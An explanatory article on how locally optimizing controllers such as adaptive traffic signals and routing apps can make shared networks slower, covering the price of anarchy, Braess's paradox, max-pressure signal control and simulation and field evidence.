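# When locally optimizing AI agents degrade the networks they share

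## Local goals, shared capacity and what counts as a worse outcome

Automated controllers now run parts of many shared systems, from road junctions to computer clusters. Most work locally, each measuring a small part of the system and acting to improve one number. Engineers build them this way because a local controller needs little data and keeps working when a distant part of the system fails. But controllers on the same network draw on the same capacity, so one controller's gain can cause larger losses for others. Economists and traffic engineers have studied this problem for about a century, mostly on roads. AI agents that act for individual users now raise the same problem in other systems.

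A traffic light can use a sensor in the road to hold its green until its own queue has cleared. Its local objective, the quantity it works to improve, is the length of that queue. It does not measure traffic on the street beyond the junction, where the released cars end up. A routing program on a phone compares several routes and shows its user the fastest, so its local objective is one user's travel time. A software agent that books time on a shared server has one user's job to finish, and when it takes an early slot, nobody else can use that slot. Paliskara and Namchittai (2026), in *Worse Together*, study a similar case, in which AI agents for different users draw on one compute budget.

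Each network also has a system objective, such as the total travel time of all drivers or the number of jobs the server completes for everyone. The local and system objectives often agree, as when a shorter queue at one light also benefits the city. They conflict when a choice harms other people in a way the chooser does not take into account, which economists call an externality. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a driver who takes a congested freeway to save a minute or two and delays everyone behind by a few seconds each. With enough cars behind, the total delay is much greater than the time the driver saves.

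The textbook also expresses this as a formula. If a road takes t(x) minutes when x cars use it, one more car spends t(x) minutes on the road and lengthens each of the x other trips by about t′(x), the slope of the delay curve. The extra car therefore adds about t(x) + x·t′(x) minutes of travel in total. The driver's clock and the routing program's estimate show only the first term.

### Two roads

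The standard example comes from the English economist Arthur Pigou. In 1920 he described two roads between the same two points and argued that moving a few carts from one to the other could greatly help the carts that stayed. He gave no numbers, and he meant the roads to illustrate a claim about industries with rising costs (McDonald, 2013, *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*). That claim was wrong, and Pigou cut the passage from the second edition of his book. Transport economists revived the example in the 1950s.

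In a modern version, a wide road always takes 60 minutes. A short road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it is very fast when nearly empty and as slow as the wide road when everyone uses it.

| Share of drivers on the short road | Minutes on the short road | Minutes on the wide road | Average over all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| A quarter | 15 | 60 | 48.75 |
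| Half | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Three quarters | 45 | 60 | 48.75 |
| All | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Suppose every driver, or every driver's routing program, picks the faster road. The short road is faster than the wide one until every driver is on it, so drivers keep switching to it until they all use it. Everyone then needs 60 minutes, and nobody would save time by switching back. This is a user equilibrium, a traffic pattern in which no driver can get a shorter trip by changing route alone. The idea goes back to 1952, when Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* set out two criteria for how traffic might spread over alternative routes. Under one, all the routes in use take equal time and no unused route would be quicker, which Wardrop thought was a likely outcome in practice. Under the other, the average journey time is as low as possible, a pattern traffic engineers now call the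 system optimum.

If s is the share of drivers on the short road, the average trip takes 60(1 − s) + 60s² minutes. The system optimum is s = ½, where the average is lowest, at 45 minutes. A driver who switches to the short road saves 60 − 60s minutes but adds a total of 60s minutes of delay for the drivers already on it. This externality exceeds the saving once more than half the drivers are on the short road, so further switching raises the average trip time. The last driver to switch saves almost nothing and delays the others by nearly an hour in total.

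Moving from the equilibrium to the even split would make no driver worse off, because half would still need 60 minutes and the other half would need 30. But the even split would not last on its own, since each driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching roads.

The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the system optimum. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it two years later, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019).

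*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that if delay on every road rises in a straight line with traffic, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum, for any network and any level of demand. Boyles and colleagues give a short proof. If travel times stayed fixed at their equilibrium values, no rearrangement would save anything, because every driver is already on a fastest route. Any real saving must therefore come from roads that speed up as drivers leave, and only the drivers who remain on those roads benefit. The saving is small if few drivers leave, because the road barely speeds up, and also if most leave, because few remain to benefit. On a straight-line road it peaks when half the drivers leave, and even then it is at most a quarter of the total time drivers had been spending there. The optimal total is therefore at least three quarters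 of the equilibrium total. In the two-road example, half the drivers remain on the short road and save 30 minutes each, which is exactly that quarter.

The ceiling depends on the shape of the delay curve. Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, replaces the straight line with a high power of the traffic share, so that the short road stays fast until it is nearly full. With a tenth power, selfish drivers still all need 60 minutes, but sending about a fifth of them to the wide road would cut the average to 17. For the fourth-power curves that transport planners often use, the ceiling is about 2.15. There is no ceiling for the queueing formula common in models of computer networks, in which delay rises steeply as load nears capacity, and that matters for the shared server. However, Roughgarden and Tardos show that for any delay curve that never falls as traffic grows,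 selfish routing causes no more total delay than the best possible routing of twice as much traffic.

These are worst cases, and real cities probably do much better. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate for Singapore that puts the upper bound on the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22.

### Worse than what?

Whether an outcome counts as worse depends on the baseline, and people who write about shared networks use several. One is the best achievable outcome, and a result that falls short of it is inefficient. A price of anarchy of 4/3 measures only this shortfall, so it is not an overall judgment of selfish routing programs. Two other baselines are the same network before the agents arrived and the network as it would perform today under a simpler rule, such as a signal on a fixed timer. A result worse than either of these is degradation, which is the more serious finding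 because it means that people would have been better off without the new controllers. Researchers do not use the two terms consistently, and Roughgarden and Tardos use "degradation" for the shortfall from the optimum.

The two-road example shows that the equilibrium is inefficient, but not whether a routing program made travel slower. The price of anarchy, 4/3, compares the average travel time at equilibrium with the optimum, so it is the same whatever the average was before the program arrived. If drivers had already learned from experience to take the short road, the average was 60 minutes both before and after, and the program changed nothing. If half the drivers had never heard of the short road, the program raised the average from 45 minutes to 60 by telling them about it. If everyone used to follow an old detour that took 70 minutes, the program saved each driver 10 minutes.

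The comparison with simpler rules also depends on which rule is chosen. If the alternative is that everyone keeps to the wide road, trips take 60 minutes, the same as at equilibrium. If each driver tosses a coin, a large crowd splits almost evenly and the equilibrium is 15 minutes worse. Somebody has to specify which rule the network would really use, because that isn't part of the example.

A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Wardrop reports that a one-way system in the English town of Slough raised average speed by 10 percent, from 13.8 to 15.2 miles per hour. But it also made routes less direct, so the average trip became 21 percent longer and took 10 percent more time. Speed was therefore a poor proxy for the system objective. A similar scheme on Holland Road in London lengthened trips by only 10 percent, and journey times fell by 10 percent.

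Recent studies of automated agents differ in their baselines too. Paliskara and Namchittai compare teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinating agent that serves everybody. A team that does worse than the coordinator is inefficient, because a better outcome was achievable, but the comparison doesn't show whether users are worse off than before they had agents. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) do include a period without agents in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*. They let 22 simulated human drivers settle into a stable pattern for 200 simulated days before turning some of them into vehicles that learn their routes, so a later rise in travel time can count as degradation.

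Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, ask how far total travel time can move from its equilibrium value when drivers accept routes slightly slower than the fastest, as they might if an app suggests one. If ten copies of the two-road network are joined end to end, every trip takes 600 minutes at equilibrium. If each driver instead uses the wide road in exactly one of the ten stages, with the drivers spread evenly over the stages, every trip takes 546 minutes. That is 9 percent less than at equilibrium and about 1 percent more than the fastest route then available. For straight-line delays, their bound at this tolerance allows a change of roughly 10 percent in either direction, so an app's barely noticeable detours could also leave traffic slower than if every driver took the fastest route.

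### When local control might do harm

Five conditions seem likely to determine whether local control hurts a network, and we can vary some of them in the two-road example. One is limited capacity. If the short road took 30 minutes for any number of cars, everyone would take it, and that would be the best outcome. Another is that drivers ignore the delay they cause others. If each driver weighed that delay along with their own travel time, drivers would stop moving to the short road once half of them were using it, and the equilibrium would match the optimum.

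Delayed feedback and similar decision rules cause harm in combination. Suppose the short road now takes 80 minutes times its share of drivers. At equilibrium, three quarters of drivers use it and everybody needs 60 minutes. But if all drivers choose whichever road was faster yesterday, they all take the short road one day and need 80 minutes, then all take the wide road the next day and need 60. They keep alternating, and their average is 70 minutes. The price of anarchy doesn't capture this loss, because the traffic never reaches an equilibrium. If only a few drivers switched each day, the split would drift toward three quarters and the delay in their information would do little harm. Human drivers may differ enough in habit and patience to damp the swings, while agents built on one underlying model may not. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) test this possibility in a two-road game in *Warned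 alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*.

Other users of a network also adapt to local changes. Boyles and colleagues work through a case, adapted from M. J. Smith, in which two roads meet at a traffic signal. An engineer adjusts the green times by a standard rule that suits current traffic. Drivers respond by changing roads, and the engineer adjusts again. Travel time starts at 2.11 minutes, rises to 2.26 after the first retiming and reaches 3.12 after the fifth. This is degradation by both tests, because travel time was 2.11 minutes in the earlier state and would have stayed there under the simpler rule of leaving the signal alone. Drivers' responses also produce Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down.

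Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from roads, because they have settled theory, simulations and field tests, and the results of all three can be compared by travel time. The theory dates from the 1950s. Field measurement is laborious but well understood. Wardrop calculated that reliably detecting a 10 percent change in journey time takes about 160 timed runs before the change and as many after it. Experiments with AI agents on shared servers and calendars are much more recent.

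The road evidence also has weaknesses. User equilibrium assumes that drivers know the travel times on every route they might take, which Boyles and colleagues consider a reasonable assumption for commuters but a poor one for places with many tourists. Psarou and colleagues note that simulators reproduce the movement of cars fairly well but only roughly approximate how people choose routes or vary their trips from day to day. Simulations are therefore better evidence about queues than about how drivers react to machines.

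## Traffic signals that optimize their own intersection

A traffic signal divides time at a junction among streams of traffic that would otherwise collide. The oldest signals repeat a fixed plan that engineers base on average traffic. Actuated signals can lengthen or shorten a green light when detectors register cars. Adaptive signal control continually changes the timing in response to measured traffic. Many cities use adaptive systems such as SCATS, which began in Sydney and coordinates the timing of neighbouring junctions. In other designs, each junction sets its own timing from local measurements.

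Local control keeps a junction running when distant equipment fails, and it also avoids problems of scale. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that as a network grows, central systems need more communication and computing, and their demand forecasts become less reliable. *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks* (Lämmer and Helbing, 2008) notes that finding the best signal plan is an NP-hard problem, so in practice the computing time becomes unmanageable for a large city.

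### One decision at one junction

Suppose a main street crosses a side street and each has one lane. Detectors count the cars that enter and leave each approach, and the difference is the number still on it. The controller uses this number to estimate how many cars it would have to clear if it gave an approach the green now, including those that would join the queue before it cleared. A moving queue releases about one car per lane every two seconds. Changing the lights adds three to eight seconds in which nobody crosses.

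The controller then compares its options. Suppose the main street has the green and its last six cars need 12 seconds to clear. Ten cars are waiting on the side street, and they need a five-second changeover and 20 seconds of green. If the main street finishes first, the ten side-street cars wait 12 seconds longer, for a total of 120 car-seconds. If the lights change at once, the six main-street cars wait 30 seconds longer, including five seconds for the change back, for a total of 180 car-seconds. The controller therefore keeps the main street green.

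Lämmer and Helbing turn this comparison into a score for each stream of traffic:

score = n / (p + τ + g)

Here n is the number of cars the controller expects to clear, g is the green time they need, τ is the remaining changeover time, and p is a penalty for interrupting the stream that now has the green. The score is in cars cleared per second. The main street scores 6/12, or 0.5, and the side street scores 10/30, or 0.33. The stream with the highest score gets the green, which minimizes total waiting for the cars in the calculation.

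The six cars now need room on the next road, which the score does not include. If that road is already full, they cannot leave, and the intersection stands empty under a green light while drivers on the side street, who may have a clear road ahead, wait at red. If the road is nearly full, the released cars fill it and its queue blocks the intersection behind it, which is called spillback. The blocked intersection also stops drivers who were heading elsewhere, so their queues lengthen and can block other intersections.

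A controller can also waste capacity by switching too often. With four separate streams and five-second changeovers, each full round of greens loses 20 seconds to changeovers. That is a sixth of a two-minute round, but half of a 40-second one. Quick changes shorten the wait for a lone driver on a quiet night, when the lost time doesn't matter, but at rush hour they reduce the number of cars the junction can pass.

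### Growing queues at a junction with spare capacity

Lämmer and Helbing simulated their waiting-time rule at a junction where four streams of traffic had to cross one at a time. Two streams came from two-lane main streets and two from single-lane side streets, which carried 180 cars an hour each. They measured demand by utilization, the share of time the junction must show green to one of the streams to pass all arriving cars. At low utilization, the rule produced shorter queues than a fixed two-minute cycle. Above about 0.6, when each main street carried about 720 cars an hour, queues on the side streets grew without limit. The fixed cycle remained stable at that level, so the junction had enough capacity for the traffic.

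This follows from the formula. One lane discharges at most half a car per second, so a single-lane side street can never score above 0.5, however long its queue. A two-lane main street can score up to 1. With five-second changeovers, the main street outscores the side street once it has more than ten cars to clear, even if the side street has the green and is far from finished. Side streets therefore get their green too rarely or lose it too soon. This failure doesn't depend on neighbouring junctions. It happens because the rule optimizes over only a short period, in which the wider road always clears cars faster.

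A different failure appears when two junctions feed each other. Lämmer and Helbing used a clearing policy, which keeps a light green until its queue has gone. For the single junction they considered, a suitable policy of this kind is both stable and optimal. But when they joined two such junctions by a two-way road, with the same inflow, the queues grew without limit. A light would stay green for a street that had already emptied, so cars passed only as they arrived, well below the rate at which a queue discharges. Meanwhile, cars that the neighbouring junction could have served waited at red, so its capacity also went unused. P. R. Kumar and T. I. Seidman described the same instability in factories in 1990.

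The instability depends on a loop between the two junctions. The time at which one releases a group of cars affects when the other sends cars back, so each junction's past signal timing affects its own later arrivals. Every road network contains such loops. Lämmer and Helbing complain that researchers had tested many local signal rules only at single junctions or on one-way streets, where this instability cannot occur.

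Their remedy is a second rule that overrides the first. When the expected queue on a street passes a critical size, the street joins a priority list. The controller serves streets in the order they joined, and each street leaves the list when its queue has cleared or it has used up a maximum green time. When the list is empty, the waiting-time rule applies again. The critical size equals the average number of cars that arrive during a target interval T between greens, and it shrinks to zero as the wait approaches a fixed maximum, so even a single car eventually gets a green.

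The rule can keep queues finite if

sum of changeover times ≤ (1 − u) × T

where u is the utilization. The right-hand side is the part of each interval that arriving traffic does not need, and all the changeovers have to fit into it. At the four-stream junction the changeovers add up to 20 seconds and T is 120 seconds, so u can rise to 0.83, or 1,140 cars an hour on each main street. A fixed timer with cycle T has to meet the same condition. The combined controller is therefore stable whenever such a timer would be, and it uses any slack to cut waiting.

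The stabilizing rule alone produced longer queues than the fixed cycle at every level of demand. The waiting-time rule alone caused degradation at high demand, when the fixed cycle would have served drivers better. Combining the rules produced shorter queues than the fixed cycle throughout and stabilized the pair of junctions that the clearing policy had overwhelmed. On an irregular grid of 81 junctions, the combination also produced shorter queues than a fixed plan, until the first junctions became overloaded at 18,700 entering cars an hour.

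That last comparison somewhat overstates the new controller's advantage. The fixed plan on the grid had random time shifts between junctions, so it lacked the green waves that a city's engineers would normally arrange. Lämmer and Helbing's traffic model also assumes that cars with a green light can always leave, so it can show a queue growing long enough to cause spillback, but not the blockage that follows.

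### Adding the queue ahead to the calculation

Max-pressure control brings the next road into the decision. The idea comes from radio networks, for which Leandros Tassiulas and Anthony Ephremides devised it in 1992 as a way to route packets of data. Wongpiromsarn, Uthaicharoenpong and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput*, and Pravin Varaiya in 2013 independently adapted it to traffic lights. For cars that want to go from road l to road m, the controller computes a weight:

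w(l,m) = x(l,m) − Σ r(m,p) · x(m,p)

The first term is the queue waiting to make this movement. The sum is the expected queue downstream. It runs over every road p that a driver can take after m and multiplies each queue on m by r(m,p), the share of drivers on m who go that way. For each set of movements that can have a green together, the controller multiplies each movement's weight by its discharge rate and adds up the results. This total is the set's pressure, and the set with the highest pressure gets the green.

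Suppose 20 cars are waiting to enter a road where 18 cars are already queued for a single exit. On the crossing street, 12 cars are waiting to enter an empty road. A rule that serves the longest queue gives the green to the 20 cars. Both streams discharge at the same rate, so max-pressure compares only their weights. The 20 cars have a weight of 20 − 18 = 2 and the 12 cars have a weight of 12 − 0 = 12, so the 12 cars go first. If the 18 cars were split evenly between two exits that drivers choose equally often, max-pressure would subtract 9 instead of 18. The 20 cars would then have a weight of 11, and the 12 cars would still go first.

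Subtracting one queue from the other follows from the goal of keeping the sum of the squares of all queues in the network low. The sum is large when any queue is long, so keeping it low limits the length of every queue. Moving one car from the queue of 20 to the queue of 18 lowers their part of the sum from 724 to 722. Moving one from the queue of 12 onto the empty road lowers that part from 144 to 122. The difference between two queues indicates how much the sum falls when a car moves from one to the other, and max-pressure picks the greens with the largest expected fall.

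In the model, max-pressure keeps the network's queues from growing without limit at any level of demand that some signal timing could handle, short of the very edge of capacity. It therefore matches the best possible central plan on throughput while using only local data, with no demand forecast or central computer. The proof shows that when queues are long, the expected sum of their squares falls at each step by an amount that grows with the queues, so they cannot keep growing. Lämmer and Helbing's guarantee is weaker because it only matches a fixed timer and requires average arrival rates.

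The model depends on large assumptions, however. It treats roads as able to hold any number of cars. It keeps the turning shares r fixed, whereas real drivers may change their routes when the signals change. Each turning movement has its own queue, though on many streets drivers going straight and drivers turning share a lane. Cars released from one queue join the next without any travel time. Traffic lights also lose more time than radio links when they switch. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues concede that unlimited storage is not a reasonable assumption for roads, but they use it anyway and expect their method to work where each road can hold a fairly long queue.

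The original formula doesn't account for spillback because it assumes that roads can hold any number of cars. If the queue of 20 in the example grows to 40 and the road ahead is full at 18 cars, the weight becomes 22. This is more than the competing movement's 12, so the formula gives the green to cars that cannot move. Al Asif and colleagues review several later versions that address this problem. Some divide each queue by the number of cars its road can hold, so that a movement into a full road gets a weight of zero or less. Li and Jabari's 2019 version gives extra weight to cars near the entrance of the next road, where a queue is closest to blocking the junction. It keeps the throughput guarantee when roads inside the network have limited storage, but queues on the roads leading into the network can still be any length.

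The guarantee also does not limit delay. A network can be stable and still have long queues. A single car on a side street has a weight of at most one, so it may wait a long time while a busy main road keeps the green light. Practical versions often keep a fixed cycle with a minimum green time for everyone, which gives up some flexibility.

### When the roads are already full

Even a controller with data on the next road can only choose among the movements open to it. Gayah, Gao and Nagle (2014), in *On the impacts of locally adaptive signal control on urban network stability*, studied what happens as fewer movements are open. Congested traffic tends to bunch up in parts of a network, which lowers the average flow and can end in gridlock. The researchers tested a family of signals that split green time in proportion to the density of cars on each approach. They used an analytical model and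 an interactive simulation of an idealized grid, then checked the results in more detailed simulations.

At moderate congestion, the adaptive signals spread traffic more evenly, raised average flow and made gridlock less likely, and the benefit grew with how strongly the signals adapted. In heavy congestion they had little or no effect, because queues ahead and spillback kept cars from moving even on green. Gayah and colleagues found that rerouting drivers around local congestion helped even then.

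Laval and Zhou (2020), in *Congested Urban Networks Tend to be Insensitive to Signal Settings*, compared signal policies on simulated grids of two-way streets. The edges of each grid joined up, so the number of cars stayed constant. One policy gave the green to the longest queue, one gave it to the shortest, and one ignored traffic and chose at random. Laval and Zhou ran each policy 50 times at every density from nearly empty to nearly jammed.

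Once traffic density reached roughly 70 percent of that of a standing jam, signals that chose at random moved as many cars as signals that served the longest queue. On many grids the two policies gave the same flow over a much wider range of densities, especially where blocks were short. A block counted as short if a green lasted longer than the time a car took to drive the block plus the time a jam took to spread back along it. Short blocks fill quickly, so spillback is common on them.

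Giving the green light to the shortest queue was meant as the worst possible policy, yet it sometimes moved the most cars on congested grids where at most 30 percent of drivers turned. The lights eventually stayed green along some streets and red on the streets that crossed them. No city could run its signals that way, but the result shows that a rule based on queue length at one junction can be a very poor guide to flow through a network.

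If random lights perform as well as responsive ones, responsive lights neither ease the jam nor make it worse. However, Laval and Zhou's simulation assumes that lights change without any lost time, so it cannot measure the delay that frequent switching causes. It also fixes the number of cars in advance, so it cannot show whether better signals would have kept the network from filling up.

### How local rules perform in realistic tests

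de Gier, Garoni and Rojas (2010), in *Traffic flow on realistic road networks with adaptive traffic lights*, measured what information about the next road is worth. They simulated 14 signalized junctions in Kew, a suburb of Melbourne, using detector data from a weekday-style morning peak between 6:30 and 10:00. One local rule scored each movement by how full its incoming lane was. Another multiplied that figure by the share of the outgoing lane that was still free. Both also took into account how long a movement had been waiting, so that no driver faced a red light indefinitely.

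| Signals in the Kew simulation | Average trip, minutes | Standard deviation, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | 10.95 | 12.73 |
| Local rule, incoming lanes only (best setting) | 9.78 | 9.48 |
| Local rule, incoming and outgoing lanes (best setting) | 9.29 | 9.14 |

Most of the gain came from responding to traffic at all. Information about the outgoing lane cut the average trip by a further 5 percent. On a square grid, it helped by 2 to 5 percent when traffic was dense or mostly ran in one direction. It made no visible difference in light traffic, as expected, since the controller has no congestion to avoid when the road ahead is clear. The simulation omitted trams and pedestrians. It also assumed that cars leaving the area always found the road clear, so queues outside the area could not back up into it.

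Pedestrians matter a great deal. In *Investigation of Self-Organizing Traffic Signal Control with Graphical Signal Performance Measures*, Day and Bullock (2016) tested a rule by Carlos Gershenson that switches the signal when clearly more cars are approaching the red light than the green one. In Gershenson's original tests, cars that left one side of the map re-entered on the other, and groups of cars settled into a regular pattern of meeting green lights. Day and Bullock reproduced this pattern on a similar looped network, then applied the rule to a model of ten junctions in downtown Anderson, Indiana, where traffic enters, turns and leaves. There they compared it with an actuated plan that coordinated the east–west streets.

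| Traffic and pedestrian phases | Coordinated plan, vehicle-hours of delay per hour | Self-organizing rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected traffic, no pedestrian phases | 53.1 | 32.8 | −38% |
| Expected traffic, pedestrian phase with every green | 40.9 | 56.7 | +39% |
| Changed traffic, no pedestrian phases | 113.4 | 50.0 | −56% |
| Changed traffic, pedestrian phase with every green | 75.6 | 71.4 | −6% |

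The 39 percent increase is degradation because the older plan would have served the same traffic better. Without pedestrian phases, the self-organizing lights completed a full round in a little over 30 seconds, about half the time of the coordinated plan, so drivers who met a red light didn't wait long. People on foot need several seconds to start and more to finish crossing, so pedestrian phases stretched the rounds to more than a minute. East–west drivers had then lost their coordinated greens, and north–south drivers had gained little in return. Day and Bullock describe a pedestrian phase with every green as an extreme case, though it is common in city centres during business hours.

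The table probably also overstates the gains. With expected traffic, the coordinated plan did worse without pedestrian phases than with them, because its short north–south greens ended before groups of cars arrived. A city could keep the longer greens from the plan with pedestrian phases, which resulted in 40.9 vehicle-hours. The self-organizing rule's 32.8 is an improvement of about 20 percent over that plan, instead of 38 percent over the one with short greens. The advantage is more convincing for the changed traffic, for which nobody had tuned the coordinated plan, and adapting to unexpected traffic is the main reason to install such signals.

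*Slower but Faster* (Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing, November 2026) reports the strongest results for local rules under heavy load. It compares fixed and actuated signals with two self-organizing ones in simulations of a regular grid of 16 junctions and an irregular version with some diagonal streets. Analytic+ implements Lämmer and Helbing's pair of rules. AcoLight ends a green when the cars it serves cannot move, and gives priority to any queue that has reached back to the previous junction. Demand ranged from a base level to three times that level, with additional ten-minute surges.

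On the regular grid, self-organizing signals performed better than actuated signals at up to twice the base demand and matched them at three times. On the irregular network, their advantage grew as the load increased. At triple demand with the largest surges, vehicles completed about 18,500 trips in four hours under either type of self-organizing signal, 17,300 under actuated signals and 14,000 under fixed signals. Average delay stayed below 90 seconds with the self-organizing signals and reached 611 seconds with the fixed signals.

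This result is compatible with the finding that adaptive signals do nothing in heavy congestion, because the studies held different things constant. Laval and Zhou fixed the number of cars on the streets, whereas Dailisan and colleagues fixed travel demand. Under Analytic+, the irregular network never held more than 13 vehicles per kilometre, while under the fixed plan it filled to 122. Local rules can therefore delay jams, even if they are of little use once a network has jammed. Gayah and colleagues' results at moderate congestion are consistent with this.

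One local rule in the same simulations failed abruptly. When Dailisan and colleagues replaced every signal with a roundabout, where drivers yield to cars already in the circle, delays were the lowest of all on the regular grid. On the irregular network, flow collapsed once average demand reached about 3.1 times the base level. Full roundabouts blocked one another, no driver could find a gap to enter, and only 7,400 trips finished. Unlike a signal, a yield rule cannot stop one stream of traffic to let another clear.

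These results warrant caution because Helbing helped invent the rule behind Analytic+, the networks are synthetic, drivers keep to fixed routes, and there are no pedestrians. Pedestrian crossing times reversed the result in Anderson.

### Evidence from real streets

Field results are fewer and more modest than simulation results. Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2020 trial by Mercader and co-workers of a max-pressure controller that used travel times instead of queues. It kept a fixed cycle and divided the green time according to pressure. Travel times fell by 4 percent compared with an optimized fixed plan, a demanding baseline, but most simulations show much larger gains. In Mercader's simulations, the controller had fewer unstable runs but longer travel times.

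Also in 2020, Dixit and co-workers used crowdsourced travel data to control seven junctions in India and Indonesia. Delays on the approaches generally fell compared with fixed timing. But their controller ignored downstream congestion, so the trial didn't test full max-pressure control. Approach delay is also close to what the controller optimizes locally, and a drop in it doesn't show whether traffic on the surrounding roads became faster or slower.

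A public project in Minnesota shows how long it can take to move a signal-timing method from theory to the street. Minnesota Transportation Research's *Investigating Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing* (2023) reports simulations calibrated with data from Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis. In the simulations, max-pressure cut delays at most junctions in almost all periods, but a few junctions passed fewer vehicles than before. The next phase examined whether the algorithm could work safely with the county's signal controllers, according to *Smoother traffic flow through better signal timing*, an article from CTS, the University of Minnesota's transport research centre.

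By March 2025 the algorithm had not yet run a public junction. Minnesota Transportation Research's *Refining Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control to Improve Traffic Flow* (2025) describes a further phase, starting with more tests on a signal cabinet at the county's traffic management centre. These tests would cover pedestrian calls, flashing yellow arrows and priority for emergency vehicles. The algorithm would then run one real signal, followed by a corridor of three to five.

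## How drivers' route choices can cancel a local improvement

The strongest results for local traffic signals come from simulations in which drivers keep to fixed routes. Real drivers reroute through a junction when it improves, and the extra traffic can cancel the gain or even lengthen everyone's trip. Navigation apps may speed up this response by showing drivers the change sooner. The mathematician Dietrich Braess published the simplest example in 1968, in which adding a new road slows every driver down. Signals that adjust to traffic can have the same effect.

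### A new road that lengthens every trip

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city centre each morning. The northern route begins with a narrow road and ends with a wide one. The southern route begins with a wide road and ends with a narrow one. A narrow road takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it, and a wide road always takes 45 minutes. Drivers split evenly between the routes, so each narrow road takes 20 minutes and every trip takes 65 minutes.

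The city then builds a connection from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. The connection is so short that crossing it takes no time. Drivers can now use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to take this route needs 40 minutes, and others follow.

| Drivers using the connection | Minutes via the connection | Minutes on the old routes | Average over all drivers |
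|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

The connection is faster than the old routes however many drivers use it, so they all end up taking it, and each trip takes 80 minutes. Nobody can save time by going back to an old route, because that would now take 85 minutes. This is degradation because every trip took 65 minutes before the connection opened.

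A driver who switches leaves a wide road and joins a second narrow one. The first to switch saves 25 minutes and adds a total of 20 minutes to the trips of the 2,000 drivers already on that narrow road, so total travel time falls slightly. After 500 drivers have switched, the saving and the added delay are both 22.5 minutes. The last driver to switch saves only 5 minutes and adds a total of 40 minutes to the others' trips. At best, the connection could cut the average trip by about 20 seconds, and only if 3,500 drivers stayed on routes that were 22.5 minutes slower.

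The harm also depends on the amount of traffic. With 2,000 drivers, the connection would cut every trip from 55 minutes to 40. It lengthens trips only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. Above 9,000, the narrow roads are so slow that nobody uses the connection. A city that tested the connection in a quiet month could therefore wrongly conclude that it would also shorten trips in a busy month.

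When delays rise linearly with traffic, Roughgarden and Tardos's 4/3 bound limits how much a new road can increase average travel time. Drivers could still use the old pattern after the connection opens, so the new optimum is no worse than the old equilibrium. The new equilibrium is at most 4/3 of that optimum, so the average trip can take at most a third longer than before. Here the increase is 23 percent. Smith (2009), in *Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks*, cites a result by Valiant and Roughgarden that large random networks approach the 4/3 ratio for an unfavourably chosen traffic load.

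Steeper delay curves remove this protection. Suppose a narrow road still takes 40 minutes with all 4,000 drivers on it, but its delay rises with the fourth power of traffic. With half the drivers, it takes only 2.5 minutes. Every trip then takes 47.5 minutes before the connection opens and 80 afterwards, an increase of 68 percent. With a steep curve, a half-empty road is very fast, so drivers lose much more when everyone uses it.

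The price-of-anarchy estimate for Singapore implies that perfect routing there would save at most 10 to 18 percent of travel time. *Route Control-Simulation Experiments* simulated three signal-controlled networks under five patterns of demand and found that controlling routes could save between 0 and 25 percent of journey time. A 25 percent saving corresponds to a price of anarchy of 4/3. Neither estimate shows whether any particular road makes traffic worse.

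As Smith points out, the city could undo the harm equally well by slowing the connection instead of closing it. If the connection takes c minutes to cross, with c between 5 and 25, every trip takes 90 − c minutes. Drivers use the connection until it is no faster than the old routes, so a slower connection attracts fewer of them and leaves the narrow roads less crowded. At 25 minutes nobody uses it and trips take 65 minutes again. A toll that drivers valued at 25 minutes would have the same effect. Conversely, an engineer who cut the crossing time from 25 minutes to 5 would record a large local improvement but add 20 minutes to every trip.

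### Green time that follows the traffic

Responsive signals and drivers' route choices form a feedback loop. When more cars take a road, the signal gives it more green time, which shortens the wait and attracts still more cars. The other roads at the junction lose green time and drivers.

Conventional timing methods leave this loop out. The best known, Webster's method (1958), takes the measured traffic as given and calculates green times that keep delay at the junction low. In the textbook case of the signal retimed five times, such adjustments slowed traffic. *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example* (Smith, 1979) showed that repeated adjustments using Webster's method can also reduce the amount of traffic a network can carry.

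Smith's 2009 paper analyzes a version in which two routes to the same destination meet at a signal. One route is short and narrow, and the other is longer but twice as wide. Suppose, for illustration, that a continuous green lets through 30 cars a minute from the narrow road or 60 from the wide one, and that the wide route takes two minutes longer when there are no queues.

Suppose both routes take equally long and the narrow one has more cars. The narrow route takes two minutes less to drive, so its drivers must be waiting two minutes longer at the signal. Because the narrow road has both more cars and longer waits, the signal can reduce total delay by giving it some of the wide road's green time. This works only until drivers react. The narrow route is now faster, so some drivers switch to it until the times are equal again. The narrow road then has even more cars, which still wait longer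 than those on the wide road, so the signal gives it more green time.

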